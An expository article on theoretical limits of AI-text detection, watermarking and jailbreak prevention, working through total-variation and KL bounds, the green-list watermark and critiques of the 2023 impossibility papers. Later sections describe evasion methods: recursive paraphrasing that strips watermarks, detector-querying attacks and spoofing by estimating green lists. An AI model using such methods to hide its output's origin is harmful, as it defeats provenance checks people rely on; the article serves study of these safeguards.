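# Impossibility results for AI-text detection, watermarking and jailbreak prevention

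## Telling two sources of text apart: the tools the results share

An impossibility result is a proof that a task cannot be done if certain assumptions hold. Three such results from 2023 concern safeguards around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) showed that even the best possible detector of AI-written text does worse as a model's writing comes closer to human writing. A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a model's output to recognise it later. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker who can judge a text's quality and make small random changes to it can remove any watermark without making the text worse. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues,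 2023) proved, within its own framework, that if a model has any chance of showing some behaviour, some prompt will bring that behaviour out.

The three proofs use the same tools from statistics and cryptography. Each depends on whether two sources of text are close, or whether an adversary can make them close, because no test can reliably tell apart sources that are close enough. The scope of the conclusions depends on the threat model, which specifies the adversary's knowledge, permitted actions and resources.

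### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more. The model uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The program draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

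The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.2, the second 0.5 after the first, and the third 0.1 after both, the three-token text has probability 0.01. A model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings therefore assigns a probability to every possible text, called its text distribution.

Describing human writers in the same way takes some idealisation. Santiago Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that there is no canonical distribution of human prose, since a schoolchild's exam answer and a novelist's fifteenth draft hardly come from one stable source. He adds that a single model's output varies with its version, prompt and sampling settings. He concludes that a general-purpose detector must distinguish two families of distributions rather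 than two fixed distributions. The theorems take a pair of distributions as given, and much of the disagreement about what they mean in practice is about which pair to use.

### Total variation distance and the smallest possible error

Suppose that only four texts exist, and that a human source and an AI source produce them with these probabilities:

| Text | Human | AI | Smaller of the two | AI divided by human |
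|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.00 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | |

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. The set containing C and D has probability 0.70 under the AI source and 0.30 under the human source. No other set has a larger gap, so TV is 0.40. Adding up the absolute differences in each row and halving the total gives the same number. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common.

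Suppose a fair coin chooses the source, and a tester who knows the whole table sees one text and names its source. If the text is A, the tester should answer "human", which is wrong when the AI source wrote A. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Whatever the tester answers, each row adds at least half of its smaller entry to the average error. The smaller entries sum to 0.60, so the lowest average error anyone can reach is 0.30.

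The smaller entries always sum to 1 − TV. If both sources are equally likely beforehand (equal priors), the smallest average error any test can achieve is therefore (1 − TV)/2. Schnell derives this identity, which is standard in decision theory, and stresses that the overlap depends on the sources, not the classifier. A better algorithm can get closer to this minimum error but cannot go below it.

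The best tester's answers can change when the priors are not equal. If nine texts in ten are human, even text D is more likely to come from a person (0.9 × 0.10 against 0.1 × 0.40). The best tester then answers "human" every time, without reading anything, and is wrong 10% of the time.

### Error rates and the likelihood-ratio test

A false accusation and a missed AI text are different harms, so researchers usually report the two error rates separately. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. A detector that flags C and D in the table has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.30. It therefore misses 0.30 of AI texts, and its two error rates add up to 0.60, which is again 1 − TV.

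No detector can do better than that sum. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) takes the general statement from Le Cam's lemma, a result in statistical decision theory. For every detector and every threshold, the false positive rate plus the miss rate is at least 1 − TV. Equivalently, TPR ≤ FPR + TV. If the TV between the sources is 0.40, a university that tolerates only 1% false positives can catch at most 41% of AI texts, and it may catch far fewer. In the table, the best test at that false positive rate catches 4%, because humans fairly often write even the most suspicious text, D.

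The best test at any given false positive rate (FPR) uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of the text under the AI source divided by its probability under the human source. It flags the texts whose ratio exceeds some threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test with the same FPR has a higher TPR. Flagging a text adds its human probability to the FPR and its AI probability to the TPR, so the best test flags the texts with the highest ratios first, starting with D at 4 to 1, then C at 1.5 to 1, and so on until it reaches the permitted FPR. If always flagging the next text would exceed that limit, the test flags it at random, with the probability that brings the FPR exactly to the limit. Any other selection with the same FPR gives up some high-ratio text for one with a lower ratio, which lowers the TPR.

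Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a curve of TPR against FPR. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarises the detector in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting half. For the likelihood-ratio test on the four texts, the AUROC is 0.75. Sadasivan and colleagues used the limit on TPR to derive an upper bound on the AUROC of any detector at a given TV.

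Nobody knows both sources' probabilities for real writing, so working detectors use substitutes, such as how predictable a text is to some language model. Schnell notes that a cruder score may lose some of the separation between the sources but cannot add any. Any limit on the likelihood-ratio test therefore applies to all of these detectors.

The probability that a flagged text came from AI also depends on the share of texts that are AI-written, so none of these rates gives it alone. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, run on 10,000 essays of which 1% are AI-written. It flags about 95 of the 100 AI essays and about 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of the same detector's flags are correct.

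### KL divergence and the length of a text

TV is awkward for long texts because it is not additive. If a source from the table produces two texts independently, the TV between the two possible distributions of the pair is 0.50, up from 0.40 for one text. No simple rule converts the TV for one text into the TV for a pair.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behaves better. It is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions, measured on text from the first:

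KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the table, the divergence of the AI source from the human source is 0.46 nats for one text and 0.91 for two independent texts, which is exactly double before rounding. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* counts KL among the divergences that "tensorize", the technical term for this behaviour, and uses such divergences to show how a test's error depends on the number of samples.

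Log-likelihood ratios add up across the tokens of a single text even though the tokens are not independent. The probability of a text is a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the earlier tokens, so the text's log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term per token. The average of that sum is the sum of the terms' averages. Two sources that differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token therefore differ by 1 nat after 100 tokens and by 2 nats after 200. Wolf and colleagues add up differences in the same way, but by sentence instead of by token.

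Pinsker's inequality leads back from KL to the error of a test:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the two sources just described, TV is at most 0.22 after 10 tokens and at most 0.71 after 100. After 200 tokens the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite divergence. At 200 tokens, where the divergence is 2 nats, this bound is 0.93, so even the best possible test errs at least 3.5% of the time when the two sources are equally likely.

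Both inequalities show that two sources with a small KL are hard to tell apart, but neither shows that sources with a large KL are easy to tell apart. For example, if the first source produces, once in a million texts, something that the second never produces, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while TV can be as small as one in a million. KL also depends on which source comes first.

### What happens when someone transforms the text

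By the data processing inequality, shortening a text, translating it or swapping some of its words at random cannot increase the TV between the sources, provided that the change is made in the same way whichever source the text came from. Any test of the transformed text can also be used on the original, because a tester can apply the transformation first and then run the test. The original texts are therefore at least as easy to tell apart as the transformed ones.

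How much TV remains depends on the transformation. If a summary records only whether the text was in {A, B} or {C, D}, TV stays at 0.40. If it records only whether the text was in {A, D} or {B, C}, each source gives each outcome probability 0.50, so TV drops to zero. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the inequality to sample size. Discarding samples is a transformation, so a larger collection is never less informative than a part of it.

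The inequality applies only when both distributions are processed in the same way. If an adversary paraphrases AI text and leaves human text alone, TV can rise or fall, so a clumsy paraphraser could make AI text easier to spot. Watermarking also changes only one distribution, since the developer deliberately alters the model's output to move it away from all other text.

### Differences that no feasible test can find

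TV takes account of every possible test, no matter how long it takes to run. Two sources are statistically indistinguishable when their TV is so small that no test does noticeably better than guessing. Computational indistinguishability is weaker because it only requires that no test that runs in feasible time does noticeably better than guessing, so it can hold even when the TV is large.

The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. A generator that turns 128 random bits into 256 has at most 2^128 possible outputs, out of 2^256 strings of that length. A test that checks whether a string is one of those outputs always flags the generator's output, and flags a truly random string with probability at most 2^−128. The TV between the generator's output and a truly random string is therefore almost exactly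 1. But the obvious way to run the test is to try every seed, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no shortcut exists for well-designed generators.

*Computational relative entropy* (2025) derives versions of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities, which relate KL and TV, for tests limited to a polynomial amount of computation.

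A proof that TV is small rules out every detector, however much computing power it has. If TV is large, a good test exists, but someone still has to find one that is practical to run. Watermark designers use this gap between what is detectable in theory and what is detectable in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe schemes whose output, averaged over the secret key, either has the same distribution as unwatermarked text or is computationally indistinguishable from it, so the watermark does not lower average quality.

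### The green-list watermark

The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues recurs throughout the literature on watermark removal. Before the model chooses a token, the program computes a hash (a numerical fingerprint) of the preceding token and uses it to seed a pseudorandom number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a constant to the logits of all green tokens, applies the softmax and draws the next token as usual. *BiMark* (2025) describes the split as the work of a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Anyone with the key can rebuild every list, while the lists look arbitrary to everyone else.

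Kirchenbauer and colleagues often set the constant to 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the model would have split its probability evenly between the green and red lists, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to 88%. When one token is nearly certain, the constant has little effect, and a red token with probability 0.99 still comes up 93% of the time even if every other token is green. This is deliberate, because the word after "Barack" should remain "Obama" whatever its colour, but it also means predictable text carries a weak watermark.

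Detection needs no access to the model. The detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and asks how surprising the count would be in text by someone who knew nothing of the lists. With G green tokens among T, and an expected green share g, the answer takes the form of a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

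If 140 of 200 tokens are green and the expected share is one half, the excess is 40, the standard deviation is 7.07 and z is 5.66. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, for which they give a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Length matters here, as it does for KL. The same 70% share of green tokens in a 50-token text gives a z of only 2.83, below the threshold.

In one trial, OPT-1.3B, an openly available model, generated about 500 news-like passages of 200 tokens each. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed the detection threshold. Leaving out the most predictable quarter of the passages raised detection to 100%. The undetected passages were typically nearly word-for-word copies of text from the model's training data.

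The z-score assumes that each token of ordinary text is green independently with probability g, which is only approximately true. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a repeated pair of words gets the same colour each time, so a human text that repeats one many times could be flagged by accident. They therefore suggest counting each repeated sequence only once. The fixed size of the green list calls for a smaller correction, which hardly matters in the simulations of *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) when the vocabulary is large relative to the text.

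Even with these caveats, the watermark has an advantage over ordinary detectors. Zhang and colleagues note in their definitions that a random key makes it possible to bound the false positive rate without assumptions about the distribution of human text.

A few edits do not remove the signal. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way. Each change can turn both the changed token and the token after it red, but the 600 tokens that remain green still give a z-score of 6.3.

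### Random walks over texts

An attacker without the key can keep making changes until little of the original choice of words remains. The mathematical model for this is a random walk over all possible texts, in which each step replaces a random piece of the current text. After a given number of steps, the walk has some probability of being at each text, and these probabilities form a text distribution. If the walk can get from any text to any other (it is irreducible) and does not return to texts on a fixed cycle (it is aperiodic), this distribution converges to a stationary distribution that does not depend on the starting text. The mixing time is the number of steps until the TV between the walk's distribution and the stationary one falls below some small value. In a toy case with 200 word slots, where each step refills one random slot with a random word, it takes nearly 1,200 steps on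 average to refill every slot at least once. The result would be nonsense, so Zhang and colleagues let their attacker reject every step that lowers the quality of the text.

### Jailbreaks

Prompts are the other way an outsider can change what a model produces. Developers train chat models to avoid certain outputs, such as offensive or dangerous ones, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes the model produce them anyway. Wolf and colleagues mention the many reported cases in which users had a chatbot play a malicious character. The attacker does not alter the model itself, but every next-token probability depends on the text so far, so an output that is very rare without a prompt, or after an ordinary one, may become likely after an unusual one. Wolf and colleagues represent this by treating the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, with weights that shift as the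 prompt grows. In these terms, a successful jailbreak brings the prompted model's distribution close to that of the ill-behaved component.

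## The total variation bound on AI-text detectors

The inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV limits a detector at one threshold at a time. Sadasivan and colleagues turned it into a limit on the AUROC, which covers all thresholds at once:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The theorem's bound depends only on the TV between the distributions of AI and human text. The human distribution may describe one person, a group or everyone who writes on the web, and the AI distribution may describe a general-purpose model or one trained to imitate that person. The theorem would hold equally for two sources of images. Sadasivan and colleagues call the result unsurprising and claim only to be the first to link this trade-off to the detection of AI text.

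### The proof

Plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of x, the true positive rate is at most x + TV, and it is also at most 1, because it is a share. The curve of every detector therefore stays on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees, reaches 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV and is flat from there on. The AUROC is the area under the detector's curve, so it cannot exceed the area under this line:

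AUROC ≤ ∫ (x + TV) dx, from 0 to 1 − TV, plus ∫ 1 dx, from 1 − TV to 1

= (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV

= 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The area above the line is a triangle whose two short sides both have length 1 − TV, so the bound can also be written as 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Some values:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.20 | 0.680 | 21% |
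| 0.50 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last row is Sadasivan and colleagues' plagiarism example, in which a school might want to catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human ones. That requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the two distributions can overlap by at most 11%. An AUROC of 0.994 looks almost perfect, but at this TV a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of human texts must still miss at least 10% of AI texts.

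The inequality behind the proof also applies to particular groups of writers. If the TV between a model's text and a group's writing is at most 0.10, a detector that catches 90% of the model's text must also flag at least 80% of the group's writing. If the group makes up 1% of all writers, flagging 80% of its writing adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so a detector can have a low overall rate and still wrongly flag most of what the group writes.

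### How tight the bound is

For a given pair of sources, the best detector may have an AUROC below the bound. The four-text example has a TV of 0.40, so the bound is 0.82, but the likelihood-ratio test reaches 0.75. An early version of the paper mentions another such pair, two bell curves that differ only in position. At a TV of 0.40, the best AUROC for them is about 0.77.

Sadasivan and colleagues prove, however, that no tighter bound is possible in terms of TV alone. For any human distribution that gives some texts a probability of zero, they construct an AI distribution, at a chosen TV, for which one detector reaches the bound exactly. The four-text example can illustrate this with a fifth text, E, that people never write. The AI source never produces A, the most common human text, and instead produces E with A's probability of 0.40. It produces B, C and D with the same probabilities as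 people do, so the TV is again 0.40.

The detector flags texts in order of rarity among humans, starting with E. Flagging E catches 40% of AI text with no false positives. Flagging D, C and B then raises the true and false positive rates by equal amounts, until the true positive rate reaches 1 at a false positive rate of 0.60. The ROC curve follows the limiting line from the proof throughout, and the area under it is 0.82.

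A real model is unlikely to avoid the most common human texts altogether while copying the rare ones, so the bound will usually be somewhat higher than the best possible AUROC, though never by much. The best test's ROC curve always contains a point that lies TV above the diagonal, and the curve never falls below the straight lines from that point to the ends of the diagonal. Its AUROC is therefore at least 1/2 + TV/2. At a TV of 0.40, the best possible AUROC lies between 0.70 and 0.82, whatever the two sources are.

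### Pseudorandom generation

Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected in a later paper that computers usually draw tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, so the prompt and seed determine the model's output. A person is extremely unlikely to write exactly one of the texts that the available seeds produce. The total variation distance between the program's actual output and human writing is therefore almost 1, and the theorem allows nearly perfect detection.

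Sadasivan and colleagues reply that such a detector exists in theory but may be infeasible to run. They define a computational version of TV as the largest difference in probability that any polynomial-time test can find between two sources. The same proof then works for polynomial-time detectors, with this computational distance in place of TV.

The remaining step compares the actual program with an imaginary one that runs the same model on true randomness. If the generator is good, no polynomial-time test can tell the two programs apart by more than a tiny amount, ε. The computational distance from human text to the actual program is therefore at most the ordinary TV from human text to the imaginary one, plus ε. Putting this into the bound gives

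AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + ε

where TV now refers to the truly random model. For cryptographic generators, ε becomes negligible as the seed gets longer.

The extension depends on the detector not having the seed, since a detector with the seed could predict the pseudorandom choices and recognise the text. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to evade detection can randomise the seed. But a developer who runs the model on its own servers can choose the randomness and keep a record of it, and keyed watermarks use this.

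### Whether better models bring TV down

The theorem does not give the TV between any actual model's output and human text. Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection becomes harder over time by adding the premise that more advanced models can come closer in TV to a given human distribution they imitate. They find this intuitive given models such as GPT-4, but concede that it is very difficult to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token texts, far too many for any sample to show how often each occurs. The researchers offer two experiments as indirect support for the premise.

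In one experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues replaced language with a source simple enough for TV to be computed exactly. They generated three-token sequences from a random table that gives the probability of each token given the previous one. They then trained small neural networks (single-layer LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences) on 20,000 of these sequences and computed the TV between each network's distribution and the true one. Larger networks came closer to the true distribution in every setting, over five trials each, and further runs with other vocabulary sizes and sequence lengths gave the same pattern.

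This supports the premise in cases where a larger network can learn more of a fixed, very simple source. It is weak evidence about passages of several hundred tokens, because small errors accumulate over the length of a text and human writing has no table of transition probabilities for a network to recover.

The other experiment uses real text. It compares the outputs of the four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with WebText, a collection of human-written web text. Sadasivan and colleagues split the vocabulary into five groups of about 10,000 tokens each and replaced every token with the label of its group, which they call a meta-token. There are only 3,125 possible sequences of five labels, so their frequencies can be estimated from samples. Over 30 runs, the average TV between the label sequences of GPT-2 and those of WebText fell with each increase in model size, at every sequence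 length.

The difficulty is that, by the data processing inequality, relabelling both sources can lower the TV but never raise it. The experiment therefore estimates a lower bound on the true distance, and a lower bound can fall while the distance itself stays the same or rises. The following example has two invented models:

| Text | Human | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
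| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| TV from human, all four texts | | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| TV from human, after merging A with B and C with D | | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Someone who saw only the merged texts would conclude that the newer model had become indistinguishable from people, although it had moved further from them. Nothing suggests that GPT-2 behaved like this, and the premise may well be true of it, but the experiment would give the same result whether or not it is.

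An earlier version of the paper estimated TV with a classifier instead, and had the same problem. Sadasivan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model suited to classification, to distinguish human text from GPT-2 text. Their estimate was the classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which they stated is a lower bound on TV. For passages of 25 to 100 tokens, the estimate was lower for larger GPT-2 models.

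For three models of the GPT-3 series, the results were less regular. Curie, the most capable, had the lowest estimates against WebText, but Babbage, the middle one, had higher estimates than Ada, the weakest. On abstracts of scientific papers, the estimates fell from Ada to Babbage to Curie at most lengths. A falling estimate shows that text from larger models is harder for this kind of classifier to detect, but not that it would be harder for every possible classifier.

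*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) tested whether human-written and model-generated texts could come from the same distribution, and in most cases the tests rejected this. So the TV is not zero, but a test with enough data will detect even a tiny difference, so we can infer little from these results about the size of the TV or its trend.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) measured distances between texts on its own scale rather than in TV. On average, model texts were 0.30 apart and human texts 0.47 apart, while the distance between the two groups was 1.60. After attacks meant to evade detection, the distance between the groups fell to 0.79, less than the distance between human texts, which was then 0.87. In these data, model texts did not resemble human texts by default, and much of the convergence came from deliberate changes to the text.

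### The argument from training loss

Another defence of the premise starts from how developers train language models. During its main training, a model learns to predict the next token of human text, and its loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. This loss is the sum of the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove, and the per-token KL divergence of the model from human text. Training that lowers the loss towards its minimum therefore lowers the KL divergence towards zero, and by Pinsker's inequality this appears to lower TV as well.

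*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) similarly argues that detection works only until a model approximates human text closely enough. It acknowledges work by Chang and McCallum on structural limits that keep language models from capturing the full human distribution, but it describes long-term convergence as the goal of training and predicts that better architectures will keep narrowing the gap.

The mathematics is correct in the limit where AI text matches human text, but a model can be close to that limit per token and still far from it over a text of ordinary length. Suppose training has brought a model's KL divergence from human text down to 0.01 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, roughly a page of prose, the divergence adds up to 5 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ √(5/2) ≈ 1.58, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives TV ≤ 0.997,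 which guarantees only that the best test is wrong at least 0.17% of the time when human and AI texts are equally common.

For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV of at most 0.20 over 500 tokens, the gap would have to be about sixty times smaller, at 0.00016 nats per token. A developer could not easily confirm that a model's gap was that small, because the loss includes the unpredictability of human writing, which can only be estimated.

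The calculation does not prove that detection is easy either, because both inequalities give only upper bounds on TV. A small gap in training loss therefore does not show whether detection is easy or hard for a single page of text.

The argument also assumes that the finished model still imitates human text. Developers train chat models further to avoid some outputs, which deliberately moves the distribution away from human writing. Sampling settings can also move it. In the GPT-3 test, Sadasivan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes likely tokens more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities, so even a perfect imitator would have produced a distorted copy of human text. The relevant human distribution may also be one student's writing, whereas the training loss measures how well the model matches the average of the web.

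### From "impossibility result" to "connection"

The paper's language became more cautious between versions, though the formula stayed the same. The 2023 abstract presented a theoretical "impossibility result" that even the best possible detector would do only marginally better than guessing against a sufficiently good language model. The revised abstract instead describes a theoretical connection between total variation and the best detector's AUROC, which can be used to study how hard detection is. In the appendix, the "Computational Impossibility Result" for pseudorandom generation became a "Computational Hardness Result".

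The change matters because the earlier label spread. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents the bound as an impossibility result, though it also specifies that the result concerns a theoretically optimal language model. The conclusion depends on that condition, because the theorem proves only that a model with a small TV is hard to detect. The revised wording no longer suggests that the theorem also proves that such models exist or will exist.

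Both versions apply to one decision about one text. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the total variation distance is larger when a detector has many texts from the same source.

### Why the bound alone does not bind a watermarked model

The theorem allows good detection of watermarked text because a watermark moves the model's output away from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be close to 1 for a watermarked model. The argument that better models imitate people more closely does not apply here, because the developer decides how far the output departs from human text.

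In the trial by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the detector identified 98.4% of texts carrying the green-list watermark, with a theoretical false positive rate close to zero. The total variation distance between watermarked and human text was therefore at least about 0.98. At that distance, the theorem allows an AUROC above 0.999.

This distance exists for someone who has the watermark key, but to an outsider the output of some watermarking schemes looks the same as ordinary model text. The developer and the outsider therefore compare different pairs of distributions, so the same model's text can be easy for the developer to detect and hard for the outsider.

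To bring watermarks back within reach of the theorem, Sadasivan and colleagues consider what happens after someone rewrites the text. Take a watermarked passage, and compare the distribution of paraphrases that a program makes of it with the distribution of paraphrases that people would make of it. The inequality becomes:

P(program's paraphrase is flagged) ≤ P(human paraphrase is flagged) + TV between the two kinds of paraphrase

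If the program paraphrases as people do, either the detector misses its paraphrases or it also flags human ones. Sadasivan and colleagues treat flagging a human paraphrase as a false accusation. This is questionable, because the people in this comparison are rewording a passage that a watermarked model wrote. If they keep long stretches of it, the watermark survives in their version and the detector is right to report it. The inequality also does not show how closely any real paraphrasing program matches human paraphrasers, or how much of the watermark either would erase.

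An adversary can also reduce the distance between human and AI text by making human text look watermarked. Sadasivan and colleagues call this a spoofing attack. They queried a watermarked OPT-1.3B one million times and estimated the green lists that follow 181 common English words. A person could use these lists to write text that the detector would flag as AI-written. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the forged human texts nearly always scored higher than genuinely watermarked ones. An attacker might use this to attribute offensive text to a company's model.

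### The paraphrasing experiment of 2023

Sadasivan and colleagues tested how much of a watermark a paraphrasing program erases. They took 1,000 long articles from XSum, a collection of news reports, and gave the first 300 or so tokens of each to a watermarked model, which continued the article for about another 300. They used the next 300 tokens of each original article as human text. The models were OPT-1.3B and the larger OPT-13B.

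The attacker then passed each watermarked passage to DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model built for paraphrasing, and fed its output back in for up to five rounds. Other runs instead used Llama 2, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters.

At a false positive rate of 1%, one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered the detection rate for watermarked OPT-13B passages from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one round with Llama 2 lowered it to 54.6%. Two rounds brought it below 50% in all settings, and five rounds brought it below 20%. The main reported result is a drop from 99.3% to 9.7%.

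An attacker who could also query the detector and kept the lowest-scoring version of each passage reduced detection for OPT-1.3B to 4.0%. On passages of only 50 or 100 tokens, the detector did about as well as guessing after the attack.

Zhang and colleagues' later theorem requires an attacker who keeps the quality of the text, so it matters how good these paraphrases were. Sadasivan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate them from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of ratings of 4 or 5:

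| Paraphraser and criterion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER, content preserved | 70.2% | 77.2% | 63.2% | 80.0% | 61.4% | 70.4% |
| DIPPER, grammar or text quality | 87.7% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| Llama 2, content preserved | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2, grammar or text quality | 96.7% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 83.3% | 88.0% |

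The paper's introduction reports that 77% of the paraphrases preserved the content well, but that figure matches only DIPPER's second round. In the fifth round, where evasion was much more successful, the share was 61.4%, and raters judged that another 17.5% had lost most of the original information. In one printed example, surgeons remove a patient's appendix in the original passage, but a large cancer and five smaller growths in the paraphrase. A grammar rating would not reveal this error because the paraphrase is fluent.

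Automated checks were more favourable. A question-answering model answered 97% of 200 questions correctly when given the original texts, 95.5% after five rounds of paraphrasing with DIPPER, and 97% with Llama 2. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 5.2 to 8.7 with DIPPER and to 10.5 with Llama 2. The abstract's phrase "only slight degradation" fairly describes the grammar but understates DIPPER's loss of accuracy in the late rounds.

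The attacks also worked, to varying degrees, on detectors that need no watermark. A retrieval-based detector stores every output of the model and searches for close matches. Its detection rate fell from nearly 100% to below 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing with DIPPER. For text from GPT-2 Medium, Sadasivan and colleagues used a much smaller paraphraser, with 222 million parameters. They tested it on DetectGPT, which classifies a text by how its probability under a language model changes when small parts of it are altered. A single pass lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. The same paraphrases had much less effect on OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector, whose detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 100% to about 92%.

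These systems are several generations old, so the figures don't indicate how accurate current detectors are. RoBERTa-large caught 92% of paraphrases at a false positive rate of 1%, which proves, up to sampling error, that the TV between those paraphrases and the human texts was at least 0.91. DetectGPT did poorly even though the distributions were this far apart, so its failure was a weakness of that detector, not a consequence of the bound. Similarly, the watermark's detection rate of 9.7% shows that few of the paraphrases still had enough green tokens, but the green-list detector measures only those tokens, and another test might have recognised DIPPER's characteristic phrasing.

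## More text per decision, and an adversary who rewrites it all

A detector often has more than one text to judge. A platform that suspects an account is a bot has all of the account's posts, and a university may have several essays by the same student. Chakraborty and colleagues' reply to the single-text limit applies to these cases, but only if the texts are independent and the adversary does not respond by moving the AI texts closer to human ones.

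### How evidence adds up

Suppose that one source, human or AI, wrote n texts independently of each other. The detector now has to separate two distributions over collections of n texts, and the earlier inequality holds with the TV between those distributions, TV(n), in place of the TV for one text. Chakraborty and colleagues take its growth from large deviations theory:

TV(n) = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n))

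The term o(n) is a correction that grows more slowly than n. C is the Chernoff information between the two sources P and Q:

C = −log min Σ P(x)^a Q(x)^(1−a), with the minimum over a between 0 and 1

One half of this result is easy to derive. The best test's two error rates add up to 1 − TV(n), which equals the smaller of each collection's two probabilities, summed over all possible collections. For any a between 0 and 1, the smaller of two numbers p and q is at most p^a q^(1−a). Summed over all collections, these products equal the one-text sum raised to the power n, so the two error rates add up to at most exp(−nC).

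For the four-text example, the sum is smallest at a = 1/2, where it is 0.89 and C is 0.117 nats. The error rates of the best test add up to 0.60 with one text and to less than 0.01 with forty.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a detector needs on the order of (1/TV²) log(1/(1 − A)) texts to reach an AUROC of A. The proof uses a simple detector. By the definition of TV, some set of texts has probability p under the human source and p + TV under the AI source. The detector counts how many of the n texts fall in this set and labels them AI if the share exceeds p + TV/2. By a standard inequality for such counts, each kind of error has probability at most exp(−n TV²/2).

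This proves that about 1/TV² texts are enough, but the theorem presents that number as a requirement, both in its wording and in its use of Ω, the symbol for a lower bound. The proof also assumes that the likelihood-ratio test always attains the AUROC bound, which it does not in the four-text example. This second error changes only the constants, because the best AUROC is at least 1/2 + TV(n)/2, so (2/TV²) ln(1/(1 − A)) texts are enough.

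The number of texts a detector really needs depends on another measure of distance. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the squared Hellinger distance:

H² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

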